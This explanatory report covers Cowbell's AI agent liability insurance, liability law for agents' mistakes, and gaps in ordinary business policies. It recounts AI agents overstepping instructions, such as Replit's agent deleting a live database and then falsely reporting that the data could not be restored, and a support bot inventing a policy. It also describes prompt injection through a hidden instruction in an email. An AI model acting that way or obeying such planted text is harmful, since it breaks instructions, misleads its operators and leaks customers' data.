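# Cowbell's AI liability insurance for small US businesses that use AI agents

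## What did Cowbell announce in November 2026?

Cowbell AI Liability Insurance is a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that let AI agents act for them. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, instead of only producing text for a person to use. For example, the owner of a plumbing company might ask a chatbot to draft a price quote, then read the draft and send it. An AI agent could read the customer's email, work out a price and send the quote while the owner is out on a job, and the company may be held to a price that nobody there has seen.

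Cowbell, a California company that sells mainly cyber insurance, announced the policy on about 10 November 2026. The summary on Cowbell's *Press Releases* page describes a standalone product, which a business buys separately from its other policies. It covers losses that follow when AI agents act without human approval, "go rogue" or produce harmful output on their own. Sales begin on 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), though some early coverage implied that the policy was already on sale. Cowbell's own headline uses the word "launches", and the summary line of Bacudo's *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (2026) states that businesses "can now insure" against their agents' mistakes. Nobody has made a claim yet, so what is known about the policy comes from Cowbell's description of it.

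The policy pays out after what Cowbell calls an "AI Incident", such as an AI tool exceeding its authorized scope or acting without a required approval. Bacudo reports that Cowbell will sell the policy through wholesale brokers on a non-admitted basis, which means the insurer does not need a license in the buyer's state. Neither that report nor Cowbell's summary gives a maximum size for businesses that may apply.

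Two Cowbell executives gave the company's reasons while promoting the coverage. Trent Cooksley, the chief operating officer and co-founder, said small and medium-sized enterprises "are giving AI greater responsibility for how their businesses operate". Simon Hughes, the chief commercial officer, said that liability now concerns "AI agents acting on their own, with no human in the decision-making chain". Hughes's description goes further than the policy. An agent can act "without required approval" only if someone was supposed to approve the action, so Cowbell evidently expects some customers to keep a person in the chain and expects that arrangement to fail sometimes.

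The trade press article *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) gave its own reason for the policy, which is that it covers situations that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out. Standard AI exclusions are also spreading. The law firm Fenwick notes that the main US writer of standard policy forms introduced one for generative AI in January 2026.

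### The company

Cowbell was founded in 2019 and is based in the San Francisco Bay Area. It began with cyber insurance, which pays for losses from events such as data breaches and ransomware, and has since expanded into professional and management liability. According to FF News' *Cowbell Announces Next Cycle of Growth, Profitability, and Global Expansion*, which carries a company release from the start of 2026, Cowbell protects about 30,000 businesses with a combined revenue of $610 billion. Their average revenue is therefore about $20 million a year, though a few large customers may raise that figure. By then, Cowbell had paid more than $275 million in claims. It also refers in its releases to a "global risk pool" of 55 million organizations, which cannot be a count of its customers.

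Cowbell has insured small firms against digital losses for several years. It is less clear how much of that experience applies to AI agents because, unlike a ransomware attack, a wrong payment by a company's own software doesn't require an intruder.

The largest documented outside investor in Cowbell is the Swiss insurer Zurich Insurance Group. Zurich invested $60 million in July 2024, which brought the total Cowbell had raised to $202 million (Cowbell, 2024). The Insurer's *Cowbell valued at $400mn+ in Zurich-backed Series C, projects profitability in 2026* put Zurich's minority stake at between 10 and 20 percent and Cowbell's value above $400 million. Owning shares in Cowbell does not oblige Zurich to pay claims on Cowbell's policies unless a Zurich company issued them.

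The new policy fits a line of business that Cowbell had been building for some time. Small firms pay small premiums, which don't cover many hours of work by an underwriter, the person who decides whether to insure a business and at what price. In July 2026 Cowbell (2026) introduced OMNI, a system in which AI agents gather information on an applicant and recommend terms while human underwriters make the final decision. The company said it could now deliver some non-admitted quotes in minutes and had cut the time needed to bring out a new product from about eight months to as little as six weeks. It announced the AI liability policy about three and a half months later.

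### Some insurance terms

Cowbell's policy combines first-party and third-party cover. First-party cover pays for the insured business's own losses. Suppose the plumbing company's agent also pays its suppliers, and a fraudster tricks it into sending $60,000 to the wrong account. First-party cover is the kind that would replace that money. Third-party cover pays for claims that other people bring against the business. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that a repaired pipe is ready for use, and the customer's kitchen floods, the customer may sue. Third-party cover would then pay for the company's lawyers and for a settlement or damages. One fault can cause both kinds of loss, which Hughes gave as a reason for combining the two kinds of cover in one policy.

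How much the insurer pays depends on the policy's limit, sublimits and retention. The limit is the most the insurer will pay under the policy. A sublimit is a lower ceiling for one kind of loss, and the retention is the part of each loss that the business bears first, much like the deductible on a car policy. For example, if the plumbing company has a limit of $1 million, a sublimit of $100,000 for misdirected payments and a retention of $10,000 (the figures are invented), it bears $10,000 of the $60,000 payment and the insurer pays $50,000. If the agent had misdirected $250,000, the insurer would have paid only $100,000 despite the $1 million limit, and the company would have borne the other $150,000. This assumes that the retention is subtracted before the sublimit applies, as it usually is.

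So a buyer learns little from the limit alone. Cowbell's summary and the trade reports give none of the three numbers for the AI policy. Real figures exist for Prime One, a cyber policy that Cowbell (2026) introduced in April 2026 for companies with revenue between $250 million and $1 billion. Its limits go up to $10 million, and its cover for biometric data is subject to sublimits, according to the Cowbell product page.

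An endorsement is a form attached to a policy that adds, removes or changes cover. The plumbing company might have one on its general liability policy that adds its landlord as an insured party, and next year the insurer might attach another that removes cover for injuries connected with AI. Both override the main text, so a business that reads only the main text can be wrong about what it has bought. Prime One customers who subscribe to Cowbell's security monitoring service may qualify for an endorsement that lowers the retention on certain covers by $25,000.

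### Admitted and non-admitted insurance

In the United States, insurance is regulated by the states. An admitted insurer holds a license in the buyer's state and files its policy wording and prices with that state's insurance department. Some states must approve the wording before the insurer can sell the policy, while others let the insurer start selling and can object later. Commercial policies generally get a lighter review than home or car insurance.

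A non-admitted insurer has no such license in the buyer's state. It sells there under separate rules for surplus lines, also called excess and surplus (E&S), a market meant for risks that admitted insurers do not want. The state does not review the insurer's policy wording or prices, but the insurer must meet financial standards and the broker must hold a special license. In many states, the broker must also look for cover among admitted insurers first. The buyer usually pays a surplus lines tax on top of the premium.

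This freedom suits a new risk such as AI agents. An admitted insurer must be able to justify its prices to a regulator, normally with records of past claims, and few such records exist for AI agents. A non-admitted insurer can set a price by judgment and change it at the next renewal. Justin Camara, who runs the US business of CFC, a competitor of Cowbell, thinks that AI, digital business models and the limits of state regulation are pushing more risk into the E&S market (Sellers, 2026, *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them*). Camara, like Cowbell, has a commercial interest in selling policies, but the point about regulation is reasonable.

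In return, the buyer gives up a regulator's review of whether the wording is fair to a small business and whether such a business could comply with it. A non-admitted policy might, for instance, require the plumbing company to record every action its agent takes, without any regulator having considered whether a firm of eight people can do that. Only the full wording will show whether Cowbell's policy has such a condition.

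A wholesale broker works between the buyer's own broker and the insurer. The plumbing company would go to the local broker who already arranges its van and liability insurance. That broker may not have direct access to specialist insurers, and so passes the application to a wholesaler who does. The wholesaler gets a quote from Cowbell and sends it to the local broker, normally without speaking to the plumbing company, and the two brokers share the commission. This gives a small firm access to policies it could not find itself, but the local broker has to explain a policy they may be seeing for the first time.

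The buyer also gives up protection if the insurer fails. Each state has a guaranty fund that takes over the unpaid claims of an insolvent admitted insurer, up to a cap that is commonly $300,000 per claim, and recovers the cost from the state's other admitted insurers. With few exceptions, these funds do not cover non-admitted policies. If a non-admitted insurer failed during the flooded-kitchen lawsuit, the plumbing company would have to pay its own lawyers and any damages, then wait as a creditor in the liquidation for a share of whatever money remained.

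Insurer Brain, an online insurance wiki, lists Prime 100, Cowbell's cyber policy for businesses with revenue of up to $100 million, as an admitted product. A small firm could therefore hold a Cowbell cyber policy that is protected by a guaranty fund and a Cowbell AI policy that usually is not. Some of Cowbell's existing customers may not expect this difference.

### Who will issue the policy?

Without a guaranty fund, it matters a great deal which insurance company is responsible for paying claims. Cowbell's summary does not name that company, and neither do Bacudo or Insurance Journal. Cowbell acts as a managing general agent for many of its products, although the trade press often calls it an insurer. In this role, it designs the policy, assesses the applicants and handles the sale, while a different company issues the policy and is responsible for paying claims.

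Cowbell's *License and Carriers* page for Australia describes the arrangement most clearly. Cowbell works there under authority from Zurich Australia Insurance Limited, and only the insurer that issues a policy is responsible for the obligations under it. In the United States, Chaucer Insurance Company issues Prime One, also on a non-admitted basis. Chaucer is rated A by both A.M. Best and Standard and Poor's, which assess insurers' ability to pay.

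Chaucer is thus one plausible issuer for the AI policy, and Cowbell's own subsidiary, Cowbell Specialty Insurance Company, is another. The Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Cowbell Specialty Insurance Company* page lists the subsidiary as approved as an excess and surplus lines company on 27 April 2023, with an active license, so it can write this type of business in at least one state. The choice of issuer affects both the buyer's security and Cowbell's incentives. If the subsidiary issues the policy, Cowbell's group loses money when it misjudges an applicant. If an outside company issues it, that company bears most of the loss and Cowbell earns its income largely from commission, although such contracts often tie part of the commission to results.

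Reinsurers insure other insurers, taking a share of the premiums and paying a share of the losses. Cowbell has its own reinsurer, Cowbell Re, and FF News' *Cowbell Unveils Adaptive Cyber Insurance* reported that 15 outside insurers and reinsurers backed its main cyber programs when Cowbell Specialty started up. By July 2024, Cowbell said it had 25 insurance and reinsurance partners. It is not public which of them, if any, have agreed to share losses from AI agents. A reinsurer normally owes its money to the insurer, not the insured business, so a long list of partners would not give the plumbing company anyone else to claim from.

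A quote or policy document usually names the issuing company. A business considering the policy in January can ask its broker for that name and look up the company's financial rating before it pays.

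## Who bears the loss when a business's AI agent makes a mistake?

The business that uses the agent usually bears the loss. An AI agent cannot own money, sign a contract in its own name or be sued, so liability falls on a person or company behind it. The business using the agent is more directly involved than the software supplier, which has normally limited its liability in advance.

An AI agent can cause a loss in three ways. It may commit the business to a bad deal, harm someone else, or spend or destroy something the business owns.

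### Deals the agent makes

Suppose the plumbing company's agent offers to replace a boiler for $3,900 when the price should have been $4,800, and the customer accepts by email. The owner might want to refuse, arguing that no person at the company agreed to $3,900.

Most of the answer comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote in 1999, long before today's AI agents. Every state except New York has enacted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. New York has its own law on electronic signatures, and a federal statute, the E-SIGN Act, also recognizes contracts made through software.

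UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program, or other automated means, that starts an action or responds to a message "without review or action by an individual". This covers an agent that sends quotes itself, but not a chatbot that drafts them for the owner to check. Under section 14, a contract can form between an electronic agent and a person, or between two electronic agents, even if no human knew about it. According to the drafters' official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Under section 9, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, so when a computer orders goods because stock is low, the order belongs to the business that set it up.

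The comments explain that "the employer of a tool is responsible for the results obtained", so the plumbing company can't avoid the $3,900 quote just because nobody at the company read it.

The company might still argue that the price was a mistake, but UETA's rules on mistakes help customers more than businesses. Suppose a customer who wants one water heater types 11 into the company's ordering page. The customer can cancel if the agent gave them no chance to catch the error, such as a confirmation screen. They must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The company cannot remove this right in its terms.

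The company has no matching right when its own agent gets a number wrong, which the comments call a "system error". If the two sides had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one followed it, that side may be able to avoid being bound by the erroneous message. Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies. In most states, a party that alone was mistaken can escape the contract only if the mistake was serious and the party did not bear the risk of it. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcement must be grossly unfair. A customer offered a new boiler for $48 has reason to know that something is wrong, but at $3,900 the customer probably thinks it is a good price, and the company loses $900.

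A court might also find that a business accepted the risk of errors by choosing to send quotes without reading them. US courts have rarely had to decide how the law of mistake applies to AI agents, so a small firm cannot be sure it could undo a bad quote.

The statute has one real gap, because its drafters had in mind software that works only within preset programming. They foresaw that AI might produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the statute's definition if that happened. Cowbell's definition of an AI Incident includes a tool exceeding its authorized scope, which is the kind of event the drafters left open. For example, if the owner has told the agent never to discount by more than 10 percent and it offers 30 percent, the owner can argue that the offer was not the company's act.

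The argument is weak against an ordinary customer, who could not see the instruction. When a human employee makes a promise that breaks a private instruction, the promise usually still binds the employer if the customer reasonably believed the employee had authority to make it. There seems little reason for a court to be more lenient with a business that used software instead.

### Statements that mislead a customer

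The best-known decision on misleading statements by a company's AI is Canadian and concerns a website chatbot that only answered questions. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. According to the reply, a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out applications after travel.

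Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about C$1,640 in total and applied for the reduced fare within a week. In the months of emails that followed, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada replied that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible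 for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

The accurate page did not excuse Air Canada either, because Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees.

The decision does not bind any US court, and Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on contract terms without producing them and gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A firm whose customers had accepted a clear disclaimer might do better, but the tribunal did not need to rule on that.

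Even so, the reasoning rests on a business's old duty to take reasonable care in what it tells customers. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental development of the law, which had earlier dealt with pre-programmed tools. Many US states recognize a similar claim, though some apply it more narrowly. The award was small, but total losses could be much larger because an agent that gives one customer a wrong answer may give the same answer to hundreds.

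### Decisions that treat people unfairly

Moffatt had no reason to pursue whoever built the chatbot. A federal case in California raises the question of whether a software supplier can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer turned him down. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

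In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the main claims to go ahead, which were that Workday's tools put older, Black and disabled job applicants at a disadvantage. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose. Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and their "agents", in the older legal sense of people or companies that act for others. Lin held that Workday could be an agent if employers had handed over the work of rejecting applicants to its software.

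More important for a business that uses such software, Lin also wrote that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party, and she found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating to software from delegating to a person. So a supplier's liability would add to the employer's own.

The case is still far from a final decision. In May 2025 the court provisionally let the age claim proceed for a group of applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard the plaintiff has to meet at this step as a "low bar". In June 2026 Lin refused to remove the claims under California law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* timeline, and she later refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claims.

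More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

Workday's defense should worry its customers. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that recruiters and managers at each employer chose whom to reject. If that argument succeeds, the employers are the obvious remaining defendants. They can still be liable alongside Workday if the argument fails.

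The plumbing company has some protection because it is small. Two of the federal statutes in the case apply only to employers with at least 15 employees, and the federal age discrimination law requires 20, so none of the three covers a firm of eight people. Another federal law, Section 1981, prohibits race discrimination in hiring by employers of any size, but the claimant must prove intent. Many state laws also cover smaller employers. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims.

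### Money and data that the business owns

The plumbing company can also lose its own property without being sued. If its agent deletes three years of customer records, the company pays to restore them and loses the income from any work it misses in the meantime.

Mistaken payments are more complicated because someone else has the money. If the agent pays an honest supplier twice, the supplier normally has to return the second payment. If it sends $60,000 to a fraudster, the company has the same legal right to the money but little chance of recovering it. The bank can often refuse to reimburse the company too. Under most states' rules for business wire transfers, a customer generally bears the loss if it authorized the payment, or if the payment passed a reasonable security check the customer had agreed to. An agent that uses the company's own login will usually pass that check. The federal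 rules that limit consumers' losses from unauthorized electronic transfers do not cover business accounts.

A business can reduce these losses in advance by setting a low payment limit for the agent or letting it read records but not delete them. These restrictions remove some of the convenience the business bought the agent for.

### Why the vendor rarely pays

Under its contract with the vendor, the business usually bears the loss, even when the vendor's product made the mistake. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the general effect in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026): "Vendor liability caps push residual risk down to enterprise deployers". Deployers are businesses that use AI systems.

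A vendor's liability is usually capped at the amount the customer paid in the twelve months before the claim arose. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used a cap like this in their standard business terms. Vendors' terms also tend to exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, and to include a warning that the model's output may be wrong. Vendors revise their terms often, so a business should check the version that applies to its account.

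Suppose the plumbing company pays $3,000 a year for an agent that handles bookings and orders. The agent misreads a supplier's catalog and orders $80,000 of made-to-measure pipework that the company can't use or return (the figures are invented). If the contract caps the vendor's liability at the fees paid in the previous twelve months, the vendor owes at most $3,000 and the company bears at least $77,000. If the company had been paying monthly for only four months when the mistake happened, the cap would be $1,000.

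The $3,000 is the most the company could recover. To get any of it, the company would have to show that the vendor broke the contract, which is difficult when the contract warns of errors, and a lawyer could easily charge more than $3,000 to try.

Often the business has no contract with the developer of the AI model. It buys the agent from a software company, which pays the developer for access to the model. The business can then claim only from the software company, whose own claim against the developer may also be capped.

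Vendors can fairly defend these limits because they cannot see what each customer's agent is doing and could not accept unlimited liability for $250 a month. The largest developers also have trouble insuring themselves. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. A large customer can sometimes negotiate a higher cap, but a small firm normally accepts the standard terms.

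The main exception concerns intellectual property. Many vendors promise to defend business customers and pay the resulting costs if someone claims that the model's output infringes a copyright or similar right. This promise, called an indemnity, is often exempt from the twelve-month cap. The vendor may refuse to honor it if the customer altered the output, switched off a safety filter or should have known that the material was infringing. The indemnity could be valuable if a photographer sued the plumbing company over an AI-generated picture on its website, but it would not cover the pipework.

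Many courts refuse to enforce a cap where the vendor acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, and a cap does not bind people who never agreed to it. The customer with the flooded kitchen could therefore sue the vendor directly, though proving that the software was legally defective would be expensive. Any money would go to the customer, and the plumbing company would benefit only if its own share of the bill fell.

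### Three losses from 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, although he had told it to make no changes. It then produced a message saying the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered the records himself.

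Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized, promised Lemkin a refund and separated test databases from live ones. Nobody published a figure for the loss. Lemkin had said he spent more than $600 on extra usage charges in his first few days, which gives some idea of what a refund could be worth. If the records had been unrecoverable, a refund of fees would have covered very little of the damage.

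Three months earlier, some customers of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, were logged out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to support, and an AI system replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription, though Cursor had no such policy. Users complained online, and some announced that they were canceling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologized and said the company had refunded the user who received the reply. Cursor therefore bore the loss, which probably came mostly from canceled subscriptions, though it did not publish a count.

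In a spring 2025 experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800, and the organizers absorbed the loss. Newer models did better when the experiment continued later that year.

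All three cases involve technology companies or people who write about technology, which is probably why the details are public. A plumbing company that loses $5,000 to an agent's mistake has little reason to announce it. Whether an ordinary policy would have covered any of these losses depends on its wording, which insurers mostly wrote with human mistakes and outside attackers in mind.

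## Which agent losses do ordinary policies cover?

Ordinary business policies cover some of the losses that AI agents cause, mainly those that resemble losses insurers already paid for. Insurers wrote these policies around events such as an injury, a data breach or a theft. According to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, cover usually depends much more on the legal nature of the claim than on the technology behind it.

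That holds only if the policy has no AI exclusion, and insurers are now adding these exclusions at renewal. Suppose the plumbing company has four common policies, none with an AI exclusion: commercial general liability (CGL), cyber, crime, and errors and omissions (E&O).

### What must happen before each policy pays

The CGL policy pays for claims that other people bring against the business. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes and updates the form that most US insurers start from. One part of the form covers bodily injury and property damage from an accident. Another covers "personal and advertising injury", a fixed list of wrongs that includes libel, wrongful eviction and using someone else's slogan in an advertisement. The insurer also pays for lawyers to defend the business, which may matter more to a small firm than having the damages paid.

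Property damage here means harm to a physical thing, or the loss of its use. The flooded kitchen qualifies. If the customer has to stay in a hotel while the floor dries, the insurer may pay for that too, because the expense results from physical damage. A purely financial loss doesn't qualify. A plumbing customer misled about a refund, as Jake Moffatt was by Air Canada's chatbot, would have no injury or property damage. Insurers leave most such losses with the business because it controls its own prices, promises and workmanship, and might take less care if insurance covered every shortfall.

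Lost data fails the same test. Courts once disagreed about whether data counted as tangible property, and in 2001 ISO changed the form to specify that electronic data does not. It later added an exclusion for most claims over lost or corrupted data. If one of the company's plumbers drops a customer's computer in the bath, the CGL insurer may pay for the computer but not for the files on it.

Cyber policies have no dominant standard wording. Covington's *Generative AI Loss Adds New Risk Area to Insurance Policies* (2023) lists security breaches, extortion threats and the restoration of electronic data among what ISO's basic cyber form covers. Cyber policies usually require a security incident or a personal data breach, according to Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology*, and a chatbot inventing a fact is neither. Many specialist policies add "system failure" cover, which pays for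 lost income and data recovery after an unplanned breakdown that no attacker caused. Some of these also cover an employee's operating mistakes.

A crime policy pays when a business loses its own money, securities or physical property to dishonesty, such as when an employee steals from the till or a fraudster uses a computer to move money out of the company's account. It doesn't cover honest mistakes. Many insurers sell extra coverage, often with a low sublimit, for social engineering fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone at the business into sending the money.

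An E&O policy pays when a client claims that the business performed a service badly and caused a loss. It is the most likely policy to cover the purely financial harm that CGL leaves out. But it covers only the services described in the policy, and usually only claims made while the policy is in force. Many building trades firms have never bought one. Technology E&O, the version lawyers discuss most in connection with AI, is meant for companies that sell technology.

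One incident can involve several of these policies. In a guide for risk managers, the insurer Chubb links AI incidents to cyber cover for privacy events, crime cover for fraudulent instructions, and E&O cover for negligent advice. Other incidents involve none of them. When the plumbing company's agent quoted $3,900 for a $4,800 boiler, nobody was hurt, nobody stole anything, and the customer had no complaint, so the company would bear the $900 loss itself.

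### Four test losses

The table shows how these triggers apply to four losses at the plumbing company. "Likely" means typical wording fits the loss, and "disputed" means coverage depends on a clause that varies between policies.

| Loss | CGL | Cyber | Crime | E&O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes the company's records, with no intruder | Unlikely: nobody is claiming against the company, and data is not tangible property | Disputed: depends on whether the policy covers breakdowns and mistakes or only attacks | Unlikely: nobody acted dishonestly | Unlikely: no client has made a claim |
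| An outsider's planted instructions make an agent leak customer data | Unlikely: insurers commonly exclude claims over disclosed data | Likely: a leak of personal data is a core cyber event, though "unauthorized access" may be contested | Unlikely: customer data is not money or physical property | Disputed: the leak must arise from a service the policy covers |
| AI-written advertising infringes a competitor's slogan | Likely: the standard form covers slogan infringement in an advertisement | Disputed: depends on whether the policy includes media cover | Unlikely: the company has had nothing stolen | Disputed: a firm's own advertising is rarely a service to a client, but some policies add media cover |
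| A customer is injured after following an agent's unsafe advice | Likely: the claim is for accidental bodily injury | Unlikely: most cyber policies exclude bodily injury | Unlikely: nobody stole from the company | Unlikely: most E&O policies exclude bodily injury |

**Deleted records.** No ordinary policy is likely to cover this loss, although it is the one most clearly caused by the agent alone. Suppose the company spends $15,000 (an invented figure) rebuilding three years of job records. A cyber insurer could argue that there was no security breach, because the agent used a login the owner had given it. If the policy also covers system failure, the insurer might argue that nothing failed, since the software received a delete command and carried it out. The company could reply that no sensible person would call this a working system. Which side wins would depend on how the policy defines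 a failure.

The company would also have to show what happened. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, by the actuary Li, describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Li notes that it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because such agents keep few records of what they do and do not always behave the same way twice. A policyholder normally has to prove that its policy covers the loss, so a company without logs could lose a claim that the policy's wording allows.

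**Leaked customer data.** An attacker can email a plumbing company a question about a dripping tap and hide in the message an instruction to forward the customer list. If the company's AI agent obeys, the attacker gets the list without a password. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It is possible when an agent can see private data, reads material from strangers and can send messages out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". An agent that answers the company's email normally does all three.

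Fenwick considers cyber policies the most stable source of cover for AI risks at present, and many businesses buy them to protect customer data. But *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives prompt injection as an example of a contested claim, because it may not count as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". The attacker only sent an email, which anyone may do, but obtained data from the company's system without permission, which most people would call unauthorized access. A policy that covers any unauthorized disclosure of personal information, however it happens, avoids most of this argument.

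The company might also claim under its CGL policy, because the standard form covers some publications that violate a person's privacy. But since 2014, ISO has offered insurers an endorsement that excludes claims over disclosed personal data, and insurers commonly add it.

The standard commercial general liability (CGL) form covers slogan infringement whether a person or software wrote the copy. The insurer can refuse to pay if the company knew it was violating someone's rights, but that would not apply to a plumbing company owner who posted an agent's text without recognizing a competitor's slogan in it. A bigger obstacle to coverage is the form's trademark exclusion, because a slogan can also be a registered trademark. Whether the policy pays can therefore depend on which claim the competitor's lawyers bring, and they have no reason to choose the covered one. Fenwick calls this "classification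 risk".

A cyber policy may help here. Covington notes that many specialized cyber policies cover "media acts", including unauthorized trademark use. The company could then have two insurers, each arguing that the other should pay first.

Suppose a customer reports a smell of gas and the AI agent tells them to relight the boiler. The customer is burned and sues. A commercial general liability (CGL) insurer might argue that the injury was no accident because the agent gave the advice deliberately. This argument is weak because the standard exclusion for intended harm depends on what the insured expected or intended, and nobody at the company expected the injury.

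A more serious problem arises if the CGL insurer has excluded professional services, as insurers sometimes do for firms that give advice. The CGL insurer could then refuse a claim because it concerns advice, while an E&O insurer refuses it because it concerns an injury. This gap existed before AI, but a firm that never meant to sell advice may now have an agent that routinely gives it to customers.

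### How a definition can decide a claim

Suppose a cyber policy covers data lost through "misuse of the system by an authorized user" (the wording is invented), and an AI agent with login credentials wipes the company's records. If the policy defines a user as a natural person, this clause does not cover the loss. If it defines a user as anyone or anything with login credentials, the company has a good claim.

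Counting an agent as a "user" does not always help the business. Many policies exclude losses that an insured person causes on purpose. If such an exclusion also applied to "users", the insurer could refuse to pay by arguing that an agent that ran a delete command had acted on purpose. If a policy does not define "user", a US court will normally give the word its ordinary meaning and resolve real doubt in the policyholder's favor. That ordinary meaning is unclear now that software logs in and does office work.

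The word "employee" raises the same problem in crime policies. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after criminals used fake video of senior executives to persuade a Hong Kong employee to transfer money. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, expects disputes over whether the transfer in a claim like this was voluntary or fraudulent.

Social engineering cover often requires that an employee relied on the false instruction. If an AI agent had made the transfer, the insurer could also argue that no employee did. The plumbing company could then lose $60,000 and recover nothing, even though the same policy would have paid if its bookkeeper had been deceived in the same way. Before letting an agent make payments, the company could ask its broker to have the insurer state in writing whether the policy covers such a loss.

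### Silent AI cover

The three "likely" entries in the table are examples of silent AI cover, which is cover for AI losses that a policy neither expressly grants nor expressly excludes. The term comes from "silent cyber". Companies used to claim for computer attacks under property and liability policies written for risks such as fires and falls. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread to businesses around the world, and insurers saw how much of this risk they might be covering without having charged for it. In July 2019 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, issued a bulletin requiring every policy either to grant cyber cover expressly or to exclude it. The rule applied first to policies for the buyer's own property damage, then to liability policies and reinsurance treaties, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow.

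Silent AI is harder to identify than silent cyber, where an insurer could usually ask whether a computer attack caused the loss. Leung and colleagues point out that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or just part of the background. If the plumbing company's agent books a job and a plumber then breaks a window, AI is involved, but few people would call it an AI loss.

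Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found no public position for 969 of the 1,430 combinations. Of the remaining 461, they judged 243 to be expressly covered, 127 silently covered and 91 excluded. They relied largely on public material, including insurers' product pages, and they say a count based on policy wordings would find much less express cover. The share of silent cover also depends on which products they included, and 14 of the 26 were products that offer AI cover.

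### The 90 percent estimate

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) gives a much larger figure for silent cover. It puts over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in silent cover as of March 2026, mostly in cyber, directors' and officers', CGL and technology E&O policies. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. The many co-authors include people from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI.

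Trout and colleagues took the 90 percent figure from *AI Fact Sheet 2026*, a document by the insurance broker Aon. They did not estimate the figure themselves, although press reports presented it as a finding of their study. Three of the co-authors work for Aon, but the study does not include an explanation of how Aon arrived at the figure. The reference list gives 31 December 2025 as the date they consulted the fact sheet, three months before the date they attach to the figure. Aon may have updated the document in between.

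Trout and colleagues also don't define the "exposure" they are measuring, and the definition could change the answer a great deal. An insurer might have 1,000 CGL policies that never mention AI and 10 policies written for AI agents, all with limits of $1 million. Measured by limits, 99 percent of its exposure would be silent. But if only 20 of the CGL customers use agents, and use them lightly, most of the insurer's expected losses may come from the 10 AI policies. Much less of its exposure would then be silent if measured by expected losses.

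Most agent risk plausibly sits in older policies, because businesses have bought so few AI policies, but the exact figure of 90 percent deserves little weight. It also doesn't mean that insurers would pay 90 percent of agent losses, since a policy that doesn't mention AI may not cover the loss at all, as with the deleted records.

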